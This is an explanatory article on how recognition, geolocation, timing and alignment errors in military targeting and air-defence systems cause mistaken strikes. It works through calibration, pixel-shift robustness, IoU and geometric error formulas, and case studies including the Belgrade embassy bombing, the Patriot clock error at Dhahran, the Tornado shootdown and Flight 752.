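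A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the answers it scores at 0.90 are correct. Engineers check this by sorting answers into groups with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with its share of correct answers. The usual summary weights each group by its size:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

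In an invented example, a model gives 60 answers at 0.90 confidence, of which 54 are right, and 40 answers at 0.60, of which 16 are right. The first group has no gap between confidence and accuracy, and the second has a gap of 0.20. The second group makes up 0.4 of the answers, so the calibration error is 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.08. Treating all the answers in the Air Force test as one group gives a gap of 0.65. If the individual scores in that test were close to 0.90, a threshold of 0.80 would have passed nearly all the answers, including the wrong ones.

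Confidence can stay high in unfamiliar conditions because of how many classifiers calculate it. The network gives each category a raw score z, and a formula called softmax converts the raw scores into shares that add up to 1:

confidence in category i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ Σ e^(zⱼ)

With two categories and raw scores of 5.0 for "launcher" and 2.8 for "truck", the confidence in "launcher" is 0.90. The formula divides all of the confidence among the listed categories, so none is left for "unlike anything in the training images". An object seen from a strange angle can also get 0.90 if its raw scores are 2.2 apart.

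Engineers can correct overconfidence by dividing all the raw scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of test images. In this example, dividing by two lowers the confidence to 0.75 without changing the label. The correction takes very little computation, but it works only for images like those test images. A constant chosen for the oblique sensor could be badly wrong for the overhead one.

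Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator cited by Defense One, calls such software brittle and attributes the problem to training images that too often come from one viewpoint. Air forces can't collect pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle as easily as carmakers can collect pictures of pedestrians, and some developers now add artificially generated images. These cover more angles but may not reproduce every quirk of a real sensor.

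### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from radar echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite. It works at night and in nearly all weather, so it is useful for finding military vehicles. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reviews about 260 research contributions to the field. The field has moved from hand-built models of how objects scatter radar waves to networks that learn from images.

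The classical design, which the Lincoln Laboratory in the United States proposed in 1993, has three stages. Pre-screening quickly removes background and passes on regions that may contain targets. Discrimination examines those regions more closely and rejects false alarms caused by natural clutter. Classification then assigns a category or a specific model. If pre-screening removes a tank by mistake, even a very good classifier cannot correct the error.

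Radar images are harder to read than photographs. Echoes from many small surfaces interfere and cover the image in speckle, the kind of grain that made birds and drones harder to tell apart in the AVID benchmark. Tall objects appear to lean towards the radar. The pattern of bright points that identifies a vehicle can also change when the vehicle turns or raises its gun. Methods that work on photographs therefore need to be adapted for radar.

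Zhou and colleagues conclude that these systems are still hard to use in real operations. They want recognisers to cope with new types of target, unseen imaging conditions and different sensors, often with very few labelled examples. They also want them to remain stable under jamming and deliberate perturbations. The Air Force recogniser failed at the first of these two requirements, whatever kind of sensor it used.

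Independent checking is also difficult. From 2020 to 2024, remote-sensing researchers published about as many papers a year as computer-vision researchers, but had only about a quarter as many public code repositories. Zhou and colleagues call for larger high-quality datasets and fairer benchmarks, which suggests that high scores on existing datasets and benchmarks do not reliably predict performance in real use.

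### What steadier recognition costs

A random one-pixel shift left DINOv2's label unchanged in more than 97 per cent of cases, and some of the changes must have corrected a wrong label. But even a low rate can produce many changed labels when the software classifies many images. On the road network with 5,000 vehicles a day, a rate of 2.4 per cent would mean 120 changed labels a day, though many would be harmless, such as a change from one kind of car to another.

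Video helps because a moving camera places the truck slightly differently in each frame. For images whose label changed under at least one of the one-pixel shifts, DINOv2 changed the label in roughly a third of the shifts (2.4 ÷ 6.5). Choosing the most common label across many slightly shifted frames would therefore often restore the usual label, but it can't help when the usual label is wrong. This estimate is calculated from still photographs.

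Software can also make its own shifted copies of a single frame. Manfredi and Wang merged the detections from four copies and raised CenterNet's score on photographs from 53.0 to 55.2, but this took four times the computing time. A drone that circles for an hour has more time for this than a missile in its last seconds of flight.

Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models were far more likely to be right about images on which their answers stayed stable, so an unstable answer could prompt a closer look. But a stable answer can still be wrong, because a model trained on the wrong images may give the same wrong answer every time.

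Blurring each map slightly before shrinking it removes some of the fine detail that causes aliasing. When Manfredi and Wang retrained Faster R-CNN this way, the gap between its best and worst scores fell from 6.4 to 4.6, and its ordinary score hardly changed. With the same change, RetinaNet's ordinary score fell from 56.7 to 55.1. Blurring also discards detail that may matter when the distinguishing part of a target is only a few pixels wide.

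Shifman and Weiss propose consistent cropping, which needs no retraining. The software gives every possible smaller crop of an image a score by a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the classifier. If the scene shifts by a pixel, the winning crop shifts with it, so the classifier receives exactly the same pixels as before. The method fails only if the winning crop moves out of the frame or a better one enters at the edge. For an image n pixels wide, a crop k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the chance that the output survives the worst shift is at least:

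((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) ÷ (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

This assumes that the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere in the image. With n = 224 and k = 140, the guarantee is 91 per cent for one-pixel shifts (Δ = 1) and 42 per cent for shifts of up to nine pixels. Measured results for one-pixel shifts were better than the guarantee. In one version of the method, DINOv2's label survived the worst such shift in 98.8 per cent of cases, up from 93.5 per cent. Its representation survived in 95.1 per cent, up from 62.4 per cent. Accuracy fell from 84.1 to 82.4 per cent.

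The crop also discards about 61 per cent of the image. This matters little when a golf ball fills much of the picture, but in a wide view of a road the winning crop might not contain the truck. The guarantee covers only whole-pixel shifts that leave the remaining pixels identical. Two successive frames from a real camera differ by fractions of a pixel and in their noise, and either difference could change the winning crop.

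Michaeli and Soudry changed the network itself. Their transformer shrinks the image in several small steps, filters out detail too fine for the next grid before each step, and leaves out the position codes. It also replaces the usual comparison of patches with one that sums over the whole image, so that a shift cancels out. They compared it with XCiT-Small, the ordinary model on which they based it:

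| Measure | Ordinary | Alias-free |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| Label unchanged by a random whole-pixel shift | 91.4% | 99.5% |
| Label unchanged by a random half-pixel shift | 89.8% | 99.4% |
| Correct under the worst whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels | 70.9% | 81.3% |
| Training time on the same machine | 69 hours | 487 hours |

These shifts were cyclic. The alias-free model also did better than the ordinary one under realistic shifts, though it was not immune to them. It loses almost no accuracy, but training takes seven times as long and the extra filtering slows the finished model. The slowdown could matter on a drone or a satellite with little computing power. A model that handles shifts well can still make errors with a new sensor or an unfamiliar vehicle.

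### What everyday photographs leave out

Most of these tests used photographs of everyday objects, which were often large and near the middle of the frame. A truck in a satellite image with a ground sample distance of 0.3 metres is about eight pixels wide, so a one-pixel shift moves it by an eighth of its width. The same shift moves a golf ball 100 pixels wide by a hundredth of its width. Shift tests on photographs may therefore understate the problem for small military targets.

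These tests may also overstate the problem. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, some of them hard to tell apart, while a targeting system may need to distinguish only a few. A developer can also train a military model on images from the one sensor it will use. The aerial test by Manfredi and Wang comes closest to a drone's view, and its gaps were slightly smaller than those on photographs. However, its detectors date from 2020 or earlier, and its images came from a public research collection.

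Photographs also can't show how often a changed score would change a decision. That depends on how many real targets score close to the weapon's threshold, and on whether its software combines several frames or uses data from a second sensor before it reports a target. A developer could measure this by taking images recorded by the weapon's own sensor, shifting them by one pixel, and counting how many reports appear or disappear.

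## How an error in the image becomes an error on the ground

Software can recognise a truck correctly and still draw the box around it slightly off. Aiming a weapon then requires converting the box into a position on the ground, using the camera angle, the drone's position and the ground height. Any of these can be wrong even when the box is right.

### Scoring the box

Engineers usually score a box by intersection over union (IoU):

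IoU = area shared by the drawn box and the true box ÷ total area the two boxes cover

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Many tests count a detection as correct if the label is right and the IoU is at least 0.5. Manfredi and Wang used this rule in their shift tests.

Suppose the software draws a box of the right size but places it three pixels too far right and three too low. If the object is 10 pixels square, the two boxes share 7 × 7 = 49 pixels and together cover 151, so the IoU is 0.32 and the detection fails. If the object is 100 pixels square, the same shift gives an IoU of 9,409 ÷ 10,591, or 0.89, and the detection passes easily.

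Le Jeune and Mokraoui (2023), in *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime*, found that this rule penalises small objects even when a person would be satisfied with the box. In a detector they trained on aerial images, smaller objects had larger position errors relative to their size. The rule also affects training, because many detectors learn box positions only from candidate boxes that overlap a true box enough. Le Jeune and Mokraoui propose raising the IoU to a power that depends on the object's size. With the settings from their analysis, the 10-pixel box would score 0.53 and pass, while the 100-pixel box would score 0.90, almost the same as before. In their user study, the adjusted score matched people's judgements better than plain IoU did.

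Neither score measures miss distance. In a satellite image with a ground sample distance of 0.3 metres, a three-pixel shift along both axes gives the six-metre truck an IoU of about 0.37, which counts as a failure even though the centre of the box is 1.3 metres off and still lies on the truck. A box that fits perfectly scores 1 even if the software then places the truck on the wrong street, because the calculation does not use a map.

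### From a line of sight to a point on the ground

To find the truck's map position, the software converts the centre of the box into a direction and extends a line in that direction until it meets the ground. For a camera at height h over flat ground, looking at an angle θ from straight down, the line meets the ground at a horizontal distance of

x = h × tan θ

If the angle is wrong by a small amount δ, in radians (a radian is about 57 degrees), the point on the ground moves by about

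error = h × δ ÷ cos²θ

The formula divides by cos θ twice. The first division accounts for the longer distance to the ground when the camera points sideways. The second accounts for the slant at which the line of sight meets the ground, which makes a small movement of that line larger along the surface. The earlier figure of five metres for a tenth of a degree at three kilometres included only the movement across the line of sight.

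If the ground is higher or lower than the software assumes, the camera's line of sight meets it too early or too late. The calculated horizontal position is then wrong by the height error multiplied by tan θ, where θ is the angle between the line of sight and vertical. This position error is zero when the camera looks straight down.

The table applies these formulas to a drone at 5,000 metres. Each pixel of its camera covers 50 microradians (millionths of a radian), or 25 centimetres of ground directly below. The error sizes are invented.

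| Source of error | Straight down | 60° from straight down | 75° from straight down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box off by five pixels | 1.3 m | 5 m | 19 m |
| Camera angle off by 0.1° | 9 m | 35 m | 130 m |
| Ground height off by 10 m | 0 m | 17 m | 37 m |
| Drone's own position off by 3 m | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| Combined | 9 m | 39 m | 137 m |

The last row is less than the sum of the others because independent errors seldom all push the same way. If the entries are typical random errors, they combine as

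total = √(a² + b² + c² + d²)

Because the errors are squared before they are added, the largest one accounts for most of the total. At 60 degrees, eliminating the box error would reduce the total only from 39.4 to 39.1 metres, while eliminating the camera-angle error would reduce it to about 18. Improving the detector's boxes would therefore hardly change where this drone's targets appear on the map.

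Which error is larger depends on the lens. With this camera, 0.1 degrees equals about 35 pixels, so the pointing error is about seven times the five-pixel box error at any viewing angle. The thermal car camera described earlier spreads a 50-degree view over only 640 pixels. Five of its pixels cover about 0.4 degrees, so its box error would exceed a 0.1-degree pointing error.

At 75 degrees, a 0.1-degree error in the camera's tilt moves the estimated position 130 metres towards or away from the drone, but the same error to the side moves it only 34 metres. The area that may contain the truck is therefore long and thin. A second drone looking from the side could shrink this area considerably, because its own long, thin area would overlap only part of the first.

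Accuracy of a tenth of a degree is a demanding standard for a small drone. *Fast Region of Interest Proposals on Maritime UAVs* (Kiefer and Zell, 2023) cites it as achievable by a drone's motion sensors when they are properly configured. The paper uses a drone's height and camera angle to calculate where the horizon should appear in video of the sea. In one example, a one-degree error in camera angle moved the calculated horizon by about 40 pixels in a 4K image, while a 10-metre error in height moved it by about one pixel. In the frames that showed the horizon, the calculated line was on average 71 pixels from the hand-marked one, though land hid the true horizon in some of them. Height error has such a small effect only on something as distant as the horizon. For a truck on the ground, a 10-metre height error can matter more than an error in the box drawn around it.

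### What drone tests have measured

Field tests with small drones support the geometry, though at heights far below 5,000 metres. Nalamothu, Sontha and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Augmented Reality for Improved Situational Awareness During UAV-Driven Search and Rescue*, placed a small whiteboard in an open field and filmed it from 10, 20 and 30 metres up. Software found the centre of the board in each of ten frames per video and calculated its position. The average error rose with height, from 1.3 to 2.5 and then 2.9 metres. It also rose as the camera tilted away from straight down. The last column shows how an error of 1.5 metres would grow if it came entirely from a wrong camera angle:

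| Angle from straight down | Measured error | Error expected from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 15° | 1.8 m | 1.6 m |
| 30° | 2.2 m | 2.0 m |
| 45° | 3.6 m | 3.0 m |

The match is rough, because GPS errors do not grow with the viewing angle, and the study's method did not account for differences in depth, which matter more in slanted views. Coarser pixels, to which Nalamothu and colleagues mainly attribute the rise with height, seem unlikely to explain errors this large. If a frame 1,920 pixels wide covered 40 metres of ground, each pixel would span about two centimetres, and an error of 2.9 metres would be about 140 pixels. Software that had found the board is unlikely to misplace its centre by that much, so errors in the recorded camera angle or drone position are a more plausible cause.

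*Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of larger drones over a farm in Michigan by a team mainly from the University of Notre Dame. The team used a terrain model, a digital map of ground height, instead of assuming flat ground. They told a drone to look at a given point, then had it calculate the position of the centre of its image. The two positions differed by 1.5 metres on average and by 4.2 metres at most.

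This test was easier than locating an unknown target because the drone used the same altitude reading to aim the camera and to calculate the position. An error in the reading therefore largely cancelled out, even when the camera was pointed at the wrong patch of ground. The readings were often wrong. At a site where the terrain model put the ground at 274 to 275 metres above sea level, one drone's altitude reading on the ground was 280 metres in one test, and 270 and 272 metres in another on the same day.

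The errors no longer cancelled when the drone had to locate a person it had detected on its own. If the drone's altitude estimate was too low, it placed the person too close to itself, because its line of sight met the modelled ground too soon. In tests at a gully, where the navigation satellites were poorly placed, errors exceeded 10 metres and one drone almost hit the trees. Annotated frames from these tests show the detector's box on the person and the calculated position some distance away.

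A drone's position is harder to determine accurately when an opponent jams satellite navigation. *ScalLoc* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets a drone find its position by matching slanted thermal video to a satellite map. The map contains no heights, which makes slanted views hard to match. Across 216 day and night flight paths, the average error was 27 metres, compared with 113 metres for a simpler version. The drone's position error would carry over to the target position. In the 60-degree example, replacing the three-metre position error with 27 metres would raise the total error from 39 to about 48 metres.

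### Target location error and the weapon's own error

The *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (U.S. Air Force, 1998) calculates the total error of a strike by statistically combining target location error (the distance between the target's reported and real positions) with the weapon's own errors, such as navigation error. Circular error probable is the radius of a circle around the target within which half the weapons should fall. For maps and measured positions, the guide usually gives the radius for 90 per cent instead.

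Confusing the two figures can have serious consequences. If errors follow a bell curve that is equally wide in all directions, the 90 per cent radius is 1.82 times the 50 per cent radius. A position accurate to 10 metres at 90 per cent is therefore accurate to 5.5 metres at 50 per cent. Someone who reads a 50 per cent figure of 10 metres as a 90 per cent figure will expect nine in ten errors to fall within 10 metres, but half will exceed 10 metres and one in ten will exceed 18. A single radius also poorly describes the long, thin spread of errors from a camera that views the ground at a slant.

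Suppose a weapon has a 50 per cent radius of five metres. If the target's location has a 50 per cent radius of three metres, the combined radius is √(5² + 3²), or 5.8 metres. If the location's radius is 30 metres, the combined radius is 30.4 metres, and even a perfect weapon would reduce it only to 30. A homing missile can correct some of the location error in flight, if it finds the right object. A coordinate-seeking weapon flies to the coordinates it receives and can't correct an error in them.

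The square-root rule applies to random errors. The U.S. Air Force guide separates these from systematic errors, which push every measurement the same way, and from blunders. Systematic errors remain unless someone compares the measurements with a reliable reference, and recording the measurements to more digits doesn't remove them. In the guide's example, an analyst can measure an object's size in an image to within six inches while the object's position on the Earth is uncertain by 100 feet. Coordinates also depend on a datum, a mathematical model of the Earth's shape with a fixed origin, so a position from one datum must be converted before a weapon that uses another can fly to it.

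For these reasons, analysts measure coordinates for such weapons instead of reading them off an ordinary map or a drone's video. The guide describes a database of paired satellite images that show the same ground from two angles. From a pair, a trained analyst can work out latitude, longitude and height, and the data come with a calculated accuracy. US military rules now require people who measure coordinates for coordinate-seeking weapons to be certified. The weapon cannot detect a bad measurement, and a position estimated from a street map looks the same as a measured one once someone has typed it into a form.

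### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. The bombs were Joint Direct Attack Munitions (JDAMs), which use GPS to steer to a set of coordinates, and all five hit the building at those coordinates.

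*Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999), a senior American diplomat's explanation to the Chinese government, traces the mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy to a street address. The CIA wanted to strike the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency at Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but had no coordinates for it. An intelligence officer took three buildings with known addresses about a mile to the east and drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti. He then applied their street numbers to that road, assuming that parallel streets were numbered alike. They were not, and the method led him to the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

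In the Air Force's terms this was a blunder, far larger than any error in the bombs' guidance. The bombs hit the place people had sent them, as reportedly happened at the school in Minab. An error of a few pixels did not cause the blunder. Satellite images of the building showed no flags or seals, and the crew, flying high at night, could not have seen any.

Several checks failed because they relied on the same information. American databases, including the list of buildings not to hit, still placed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. In his testimony to Congress as CIA director, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, Tenet (1999) puts that address about four miles away. Reviewers at the US European Command checked the target's coordinates against a database entry that mapping analysts had made, so they could not catch the original mistake.

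Nobody consulted the American officials who knew where the new embassy was. Tenet also told Congress that the target was reviewed at three CIA meetings without anyone questioning how the officer had found it, and that the file contained no warning about the location. The U.S. Air Force guide, published the year before, advised stating how accurate coordinates are. A note that this position was approximate might have prompted someone to measure it properly.

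One intelligence officer, who had learned of the target by chance, had doubts because he remembered that the headquarters was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples. That evening he found information that supported his doubts, but he left for training without passing it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the strike was planned for that night. He called Naples again and reached a different officer, who told him the aircraft was already on its way. According to Tenet, officers in Europe understood the intelligence officer to mean that the building was still a legitimate target, even if it was not the headquarters.

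These accounts come from the government that dropped the bombs. China at first rejected the explanation, arguing that American weapons technology ruled out an accident (Los Angeles Times, 1999). But an accurate bomb will still hit the wrong building if its coordinates are wrong. That possibility does not establish that the mistake was genuine, and Beijing continued to reject the American account (Los Angeles Times, 2000). The House Intelligence Committee interviewed the officer who had raised doubts and the people he had called. Its chairman said at the July 1999 hearing that the evidence so far pointed to simple miscommunication, and that nobody involved had believed the target was the embassy.

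### A battery change in Afghanistan

On 5 December 2001, north of Kandahar, a B-52 bomber dropped a 2,000-pound JDAM that killed three American Special Forces soldiers and five allied Afghan fighters. *Defense Department Report, December 5*, the official same-day account, says the bomb exploded about 100 metres from American and Afghan forces fighting the Taliban and also wounded 19 other American soldiers. It nearly killed Hamid Karzai, who became Afghanistan's interim leader, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*.

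The best-known explanation appeared the following March in the Washington Post's *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002). A senior defence official said that an American air controller had changed the battery in the GPS device he was using to target a Taliban outpost. According to Dawn's *Karzai lucky to be alive* (2002), which draws on the same report, the battery had died shortly after he entered the outpost's coordinates. When the device restarted, it showed its own position. Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire* gives the same sequence and says the controller did not realise that the bomber was now receiving his own location as its aim point.

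The evidence for the battery account is weaker than the evidence for the Belgrade address, because the original report relied on one unnamed official. An official American report released days later found that communications and procedural errors had caused several friendly-fire deaths in Afghanistan, according to the Lawrence Journal-World (2002). That finding is consistent with the battery account but does not confirm it.

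If the account is right, the GPS receiver measured its position correctly, but the restart replaced the enemy's coordinates with the controller's. Both were valid coordinates for places near Kandahar. Checking the number of digits or the strength of the satellite signal would not have revealed the mistake. The controller or the bomber's crew could have caught it by comparing the new coordinates with the ones the controller had entered before the battery died, or with the known position of his own unit.

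## Clock and alignment errors in air-defence systems

An air-defence radar measures an object's position relative to itself and records the time from its own clock. The software needs accurate times to predict where the object will go next, and it needs to know which way is north to place the object on a map. An error in the time or in the direction of north can make the system misplace the object, even if the radar measures every echo accurately.

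### How a radar predicts where to search

A missile moves a long way between two detections, and other objects may be in the sky. To add the right detection to a track, the software calculates where the object should be next:

predicted position = last position + velocity × (time of next look − time of last detection)

A tracking radar predicts where a target will appear next and processes only the echoes from a window around that position. On the Patriot, this window is called the range gate. According to the General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation for the US Congress, the radar first searches its whole beam. If it detects something with the characteristics of a Scud, the ballistic missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, the system calculates a range gate for the next look. An object inside the gate confirms that the detection is a Scud.

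A small gate reduces the computing load and the risk of attaching another object's echo to the track, the kind of mistake the software made with the bus in the truck example. But it also makes the software more likely to lose the object when the predicted position is wrong. If the gate extends 100 metres either side of the predicted position (an invented figure), a timing error of 0.05 seconds is enough to lose a missile moving at 2,000 metres per second.

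### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the nearby air base, did not fire at it. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and by then an error in its timekeeping had moved the range gate away from the missile.

The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment it started. To turn the count into seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1. But a computer stores fractions as sums of halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and no finite sum of these equals one tenth:

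0.1 = 0.0001100110011001100110011… in binary

The computer's registers, the small stores that hold numbers during a calculation, were 24 bits long. The stored value kept 23 binary digits after the point and dropped the rest, which made it slightly too small:

error per tick = 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

There are 3.6 million tenths of a second in 100 hours, so the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

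The General Accounting Office calculated how far this would move the range gate:

| Running time | Time error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 hours | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 hours | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 hours | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 72 hours | 0.2472 s | 494 m |
| 100 hours | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

These shifts imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere the same report gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would make the last shift about 575 metres but would not change the conclusion. Data from Israeli Patriots showed that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours, and Army officials said the system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. Since the shift grows in proportion to running time, it would reach 50 per cent after about 20 hours and 250 per cent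 after 100.

### Why the error did not cancel

This calculation does not fully explain why the system lost the missile, because the prediction uses the time between two radar pulses, not the time since the computer started. If both readings are too small by the same proportion, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. Skeel points out in the July 1992 article *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the remaining error would be only 0.0001 per cent of the interval, far too little to cause the loss.

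According to Skeel, the cause was an incomplete repair. When the Army adapted the Patriot to track fast ballistic missiles, programmers added a more accurate routine for converting clock time. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The software therefore subtracted a less accurate time for one pulse from a more accurate time for another.

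Suppose the radar detects a missile exactly 100 hours after starting and looks again one second later (the interval is invented). At 2,000 metres per second, the missile should have moved 2,000 metres:

| Conversion used | Last detection | Next look | Calculated interval | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old routine for both | 359,999.6567 s | 360,000.6567 s | 1.0000 s | 2,000 m |
| New routine for both | 360,000.0000 s | 360,001.0000 s | 1.0000 s | 2,000 m |
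| Old, then new | 359,999.6567 s | 360,001.0000 s | 1.3433 s | 2,687 m |

The gate was 687 metres too far along the missile's path because only one of the two times had been corrected. Two equally inaccurate times would have been harmless. Skeel attributes this explanation to "further inquiries" without naming a source. The General Accounting Office examined the Patriot's code and confirmed the loss of precision, but its report does not mention the incomplete repair. Some such mismatch must have existed, because an error common to both readings would not have made the gate's error grow with running time.

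### The warning and the late software

Designers built the Patriot to protect forces in Europe against aircraft and expected it to operate for only a few hours before moving. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions to guard cities and bases. American commanders chose not to attach external data recorders, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them. On 11 February 1991, two weeks before the Dhahran attack, the US Army received the Israeli data, which showed the 20 per cent shift.

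Army officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours or more. They still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. They did not use the Israeli figures to work out when the system would stop tracking Scuds, although the calculation was simple (8 hours × 50 ÷ 20 = 20 hours). On 21 February they told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long that was.

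The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because the Army had to arrange wartime transport by air and road. Until then, crews could have removed the error by restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

The failure at Dhahran was a miss, because the battery never engaged the incoming missile. An accurate clock would have given the battery a chance to fire but might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

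### The Tornado, March 2003

The Patriot that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 made the opposite error, a false alarm. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado's flight profile met these criteria as it began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

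One of the criteria was the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded signal from a ground unit that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Patriot could send the encrypted signal, Mode 4, throughout the engagement, but it did not have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The battery's missing communications equipment may have made the Mode 1 codes harder to obtain.

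The Tornado's own IFF had passed a Mode 4 check on the ground, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it replied to any signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for returning without a working IFF. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the Patriot from classifying the jet as a missile. The software instead treated the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile, although a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF would not reply either.

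The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed dangerous, because anti-radiation missiles home in on radars like theirs. The crew were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had little training in recognising false alarms.

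### The wider record of 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon panel, counted 41,000 friendly sorties in 30 days, when about 60 Patriot units were in the field. If every unit had observed every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistaken classifications. The true number of observations was lower, but the board put it in the millions. The panel also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.

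A Patriot destroyed a second friendly aircraft in the same campaign, a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American Patriots. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and the other two (18 per cent) destroyed friendly aircraft. The two incidents killed three airmen.

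According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had already shown the Army that the Patriot could misclassify objects, but software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and crews did not learn about it in training. Twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Apart from any general tendency to accept a machine's answer, a crew that didn't know about the flaw had little reason to doubt a missile symbol.

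The automatic design also had benefits. The Defense Science Board found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight successes and one probable success, and found that none of these missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Board still recommended giving operators more control.

### Flight 752, January 2020

On 8 January 2020 Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 a few minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences were on high alert for a counterattack. The unit that fired was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries radars and short-range missiles.

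In a factual report published in July 2020 and quoted by DW, Iran's civil aviation authority said that a human error in aligning the radar had caused a "107-degree error". The crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign its system with north, according to Janes's (2020) account of the report. Iran's final report of March 2021 puts the misalignment at 105 degrees, according to the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021).

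The effect on the airliner's heading is simple to calculate. World of Aviation reports that the aircraft was flying on a heading of 309 degrees, measured clockwise from north, and that the Tor-M1 read this as 56 degrees. With the 107-degree figure:

displayed heading = 309° + 107° = 416°, and 416° − 360° = 56°

The airliner was flying roughly north-west, on a heading of 309 degrees, away from the airport to the south-east. On the display it appeared to be flying north-east, from the direction of Iraq. Janes notes that the July report gave the false heading as 52 degrees in its text and 56 on its map. Only 56 fits a true heading of 309 and an error of 107 degrees. An error of 105 would give 54. These differences hardly affect where the threat seemed to come from.

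This was not a small error. Misalignment rotates the whole picture around the vehicle and moves an object by

error = 2 × distance × sin(misalignment ÷ 2)

At 10 kilometres, an alignment error of one degree shifts an object's apparent position by about 175 metres, and an error of 107 degrees shifts it by about 16 kilometres. At least one missile still reached the aircraft because the Tor-M1's own radar guides its missiles. The radar and missile share the same reference for north, so guidance works even if that reference is wrong. The Patriot's clock error similarly cancelled out when both readings contained it. The Tor-M1's error mattered when the operator used the display to judge where the target had come from.

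In Iran's account, misalignment was the first of several failures. The operator classified the airliner as a threat at 06:13:56. At 06:14:19 he tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He fired a missile without permission at 06:14:39, 43 seconds after classifying the airliner, and a second one 30 seconds later. A Revolutionary Guard general had earlier said that the operator mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile and had 10 seconds to decide.

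### Canada's criticism of Iran's account

Canadian officials accept part of this explanation. According to the Government of Canada report, the operator likely failed to align the system. The team found nothing to contradict the claim that he fired without approval, and no evidence that the attack was premeditated. *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, a statement for Canada's Transportation Safety Board (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021), also calls the scenario plausible but notes that Iran had provided no evidence to support it. Iran's report did not explain how the misalignment occurred, what training the operator had or why communication failed. Its investigators treated military activities as outside their remit.

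The Government of Canada report also disputes Iran's account of how the misalignment arose and lasted. Iran said that the crew introduced it at 04:54, when they moved the vehicle 100 metres. The vehicle would probably have driven such a short distance under its own power, which does not normally require realignment. Transport by trailer could have required it, because crews normally switch the system off for the journey and must check its alignment when they restart it.

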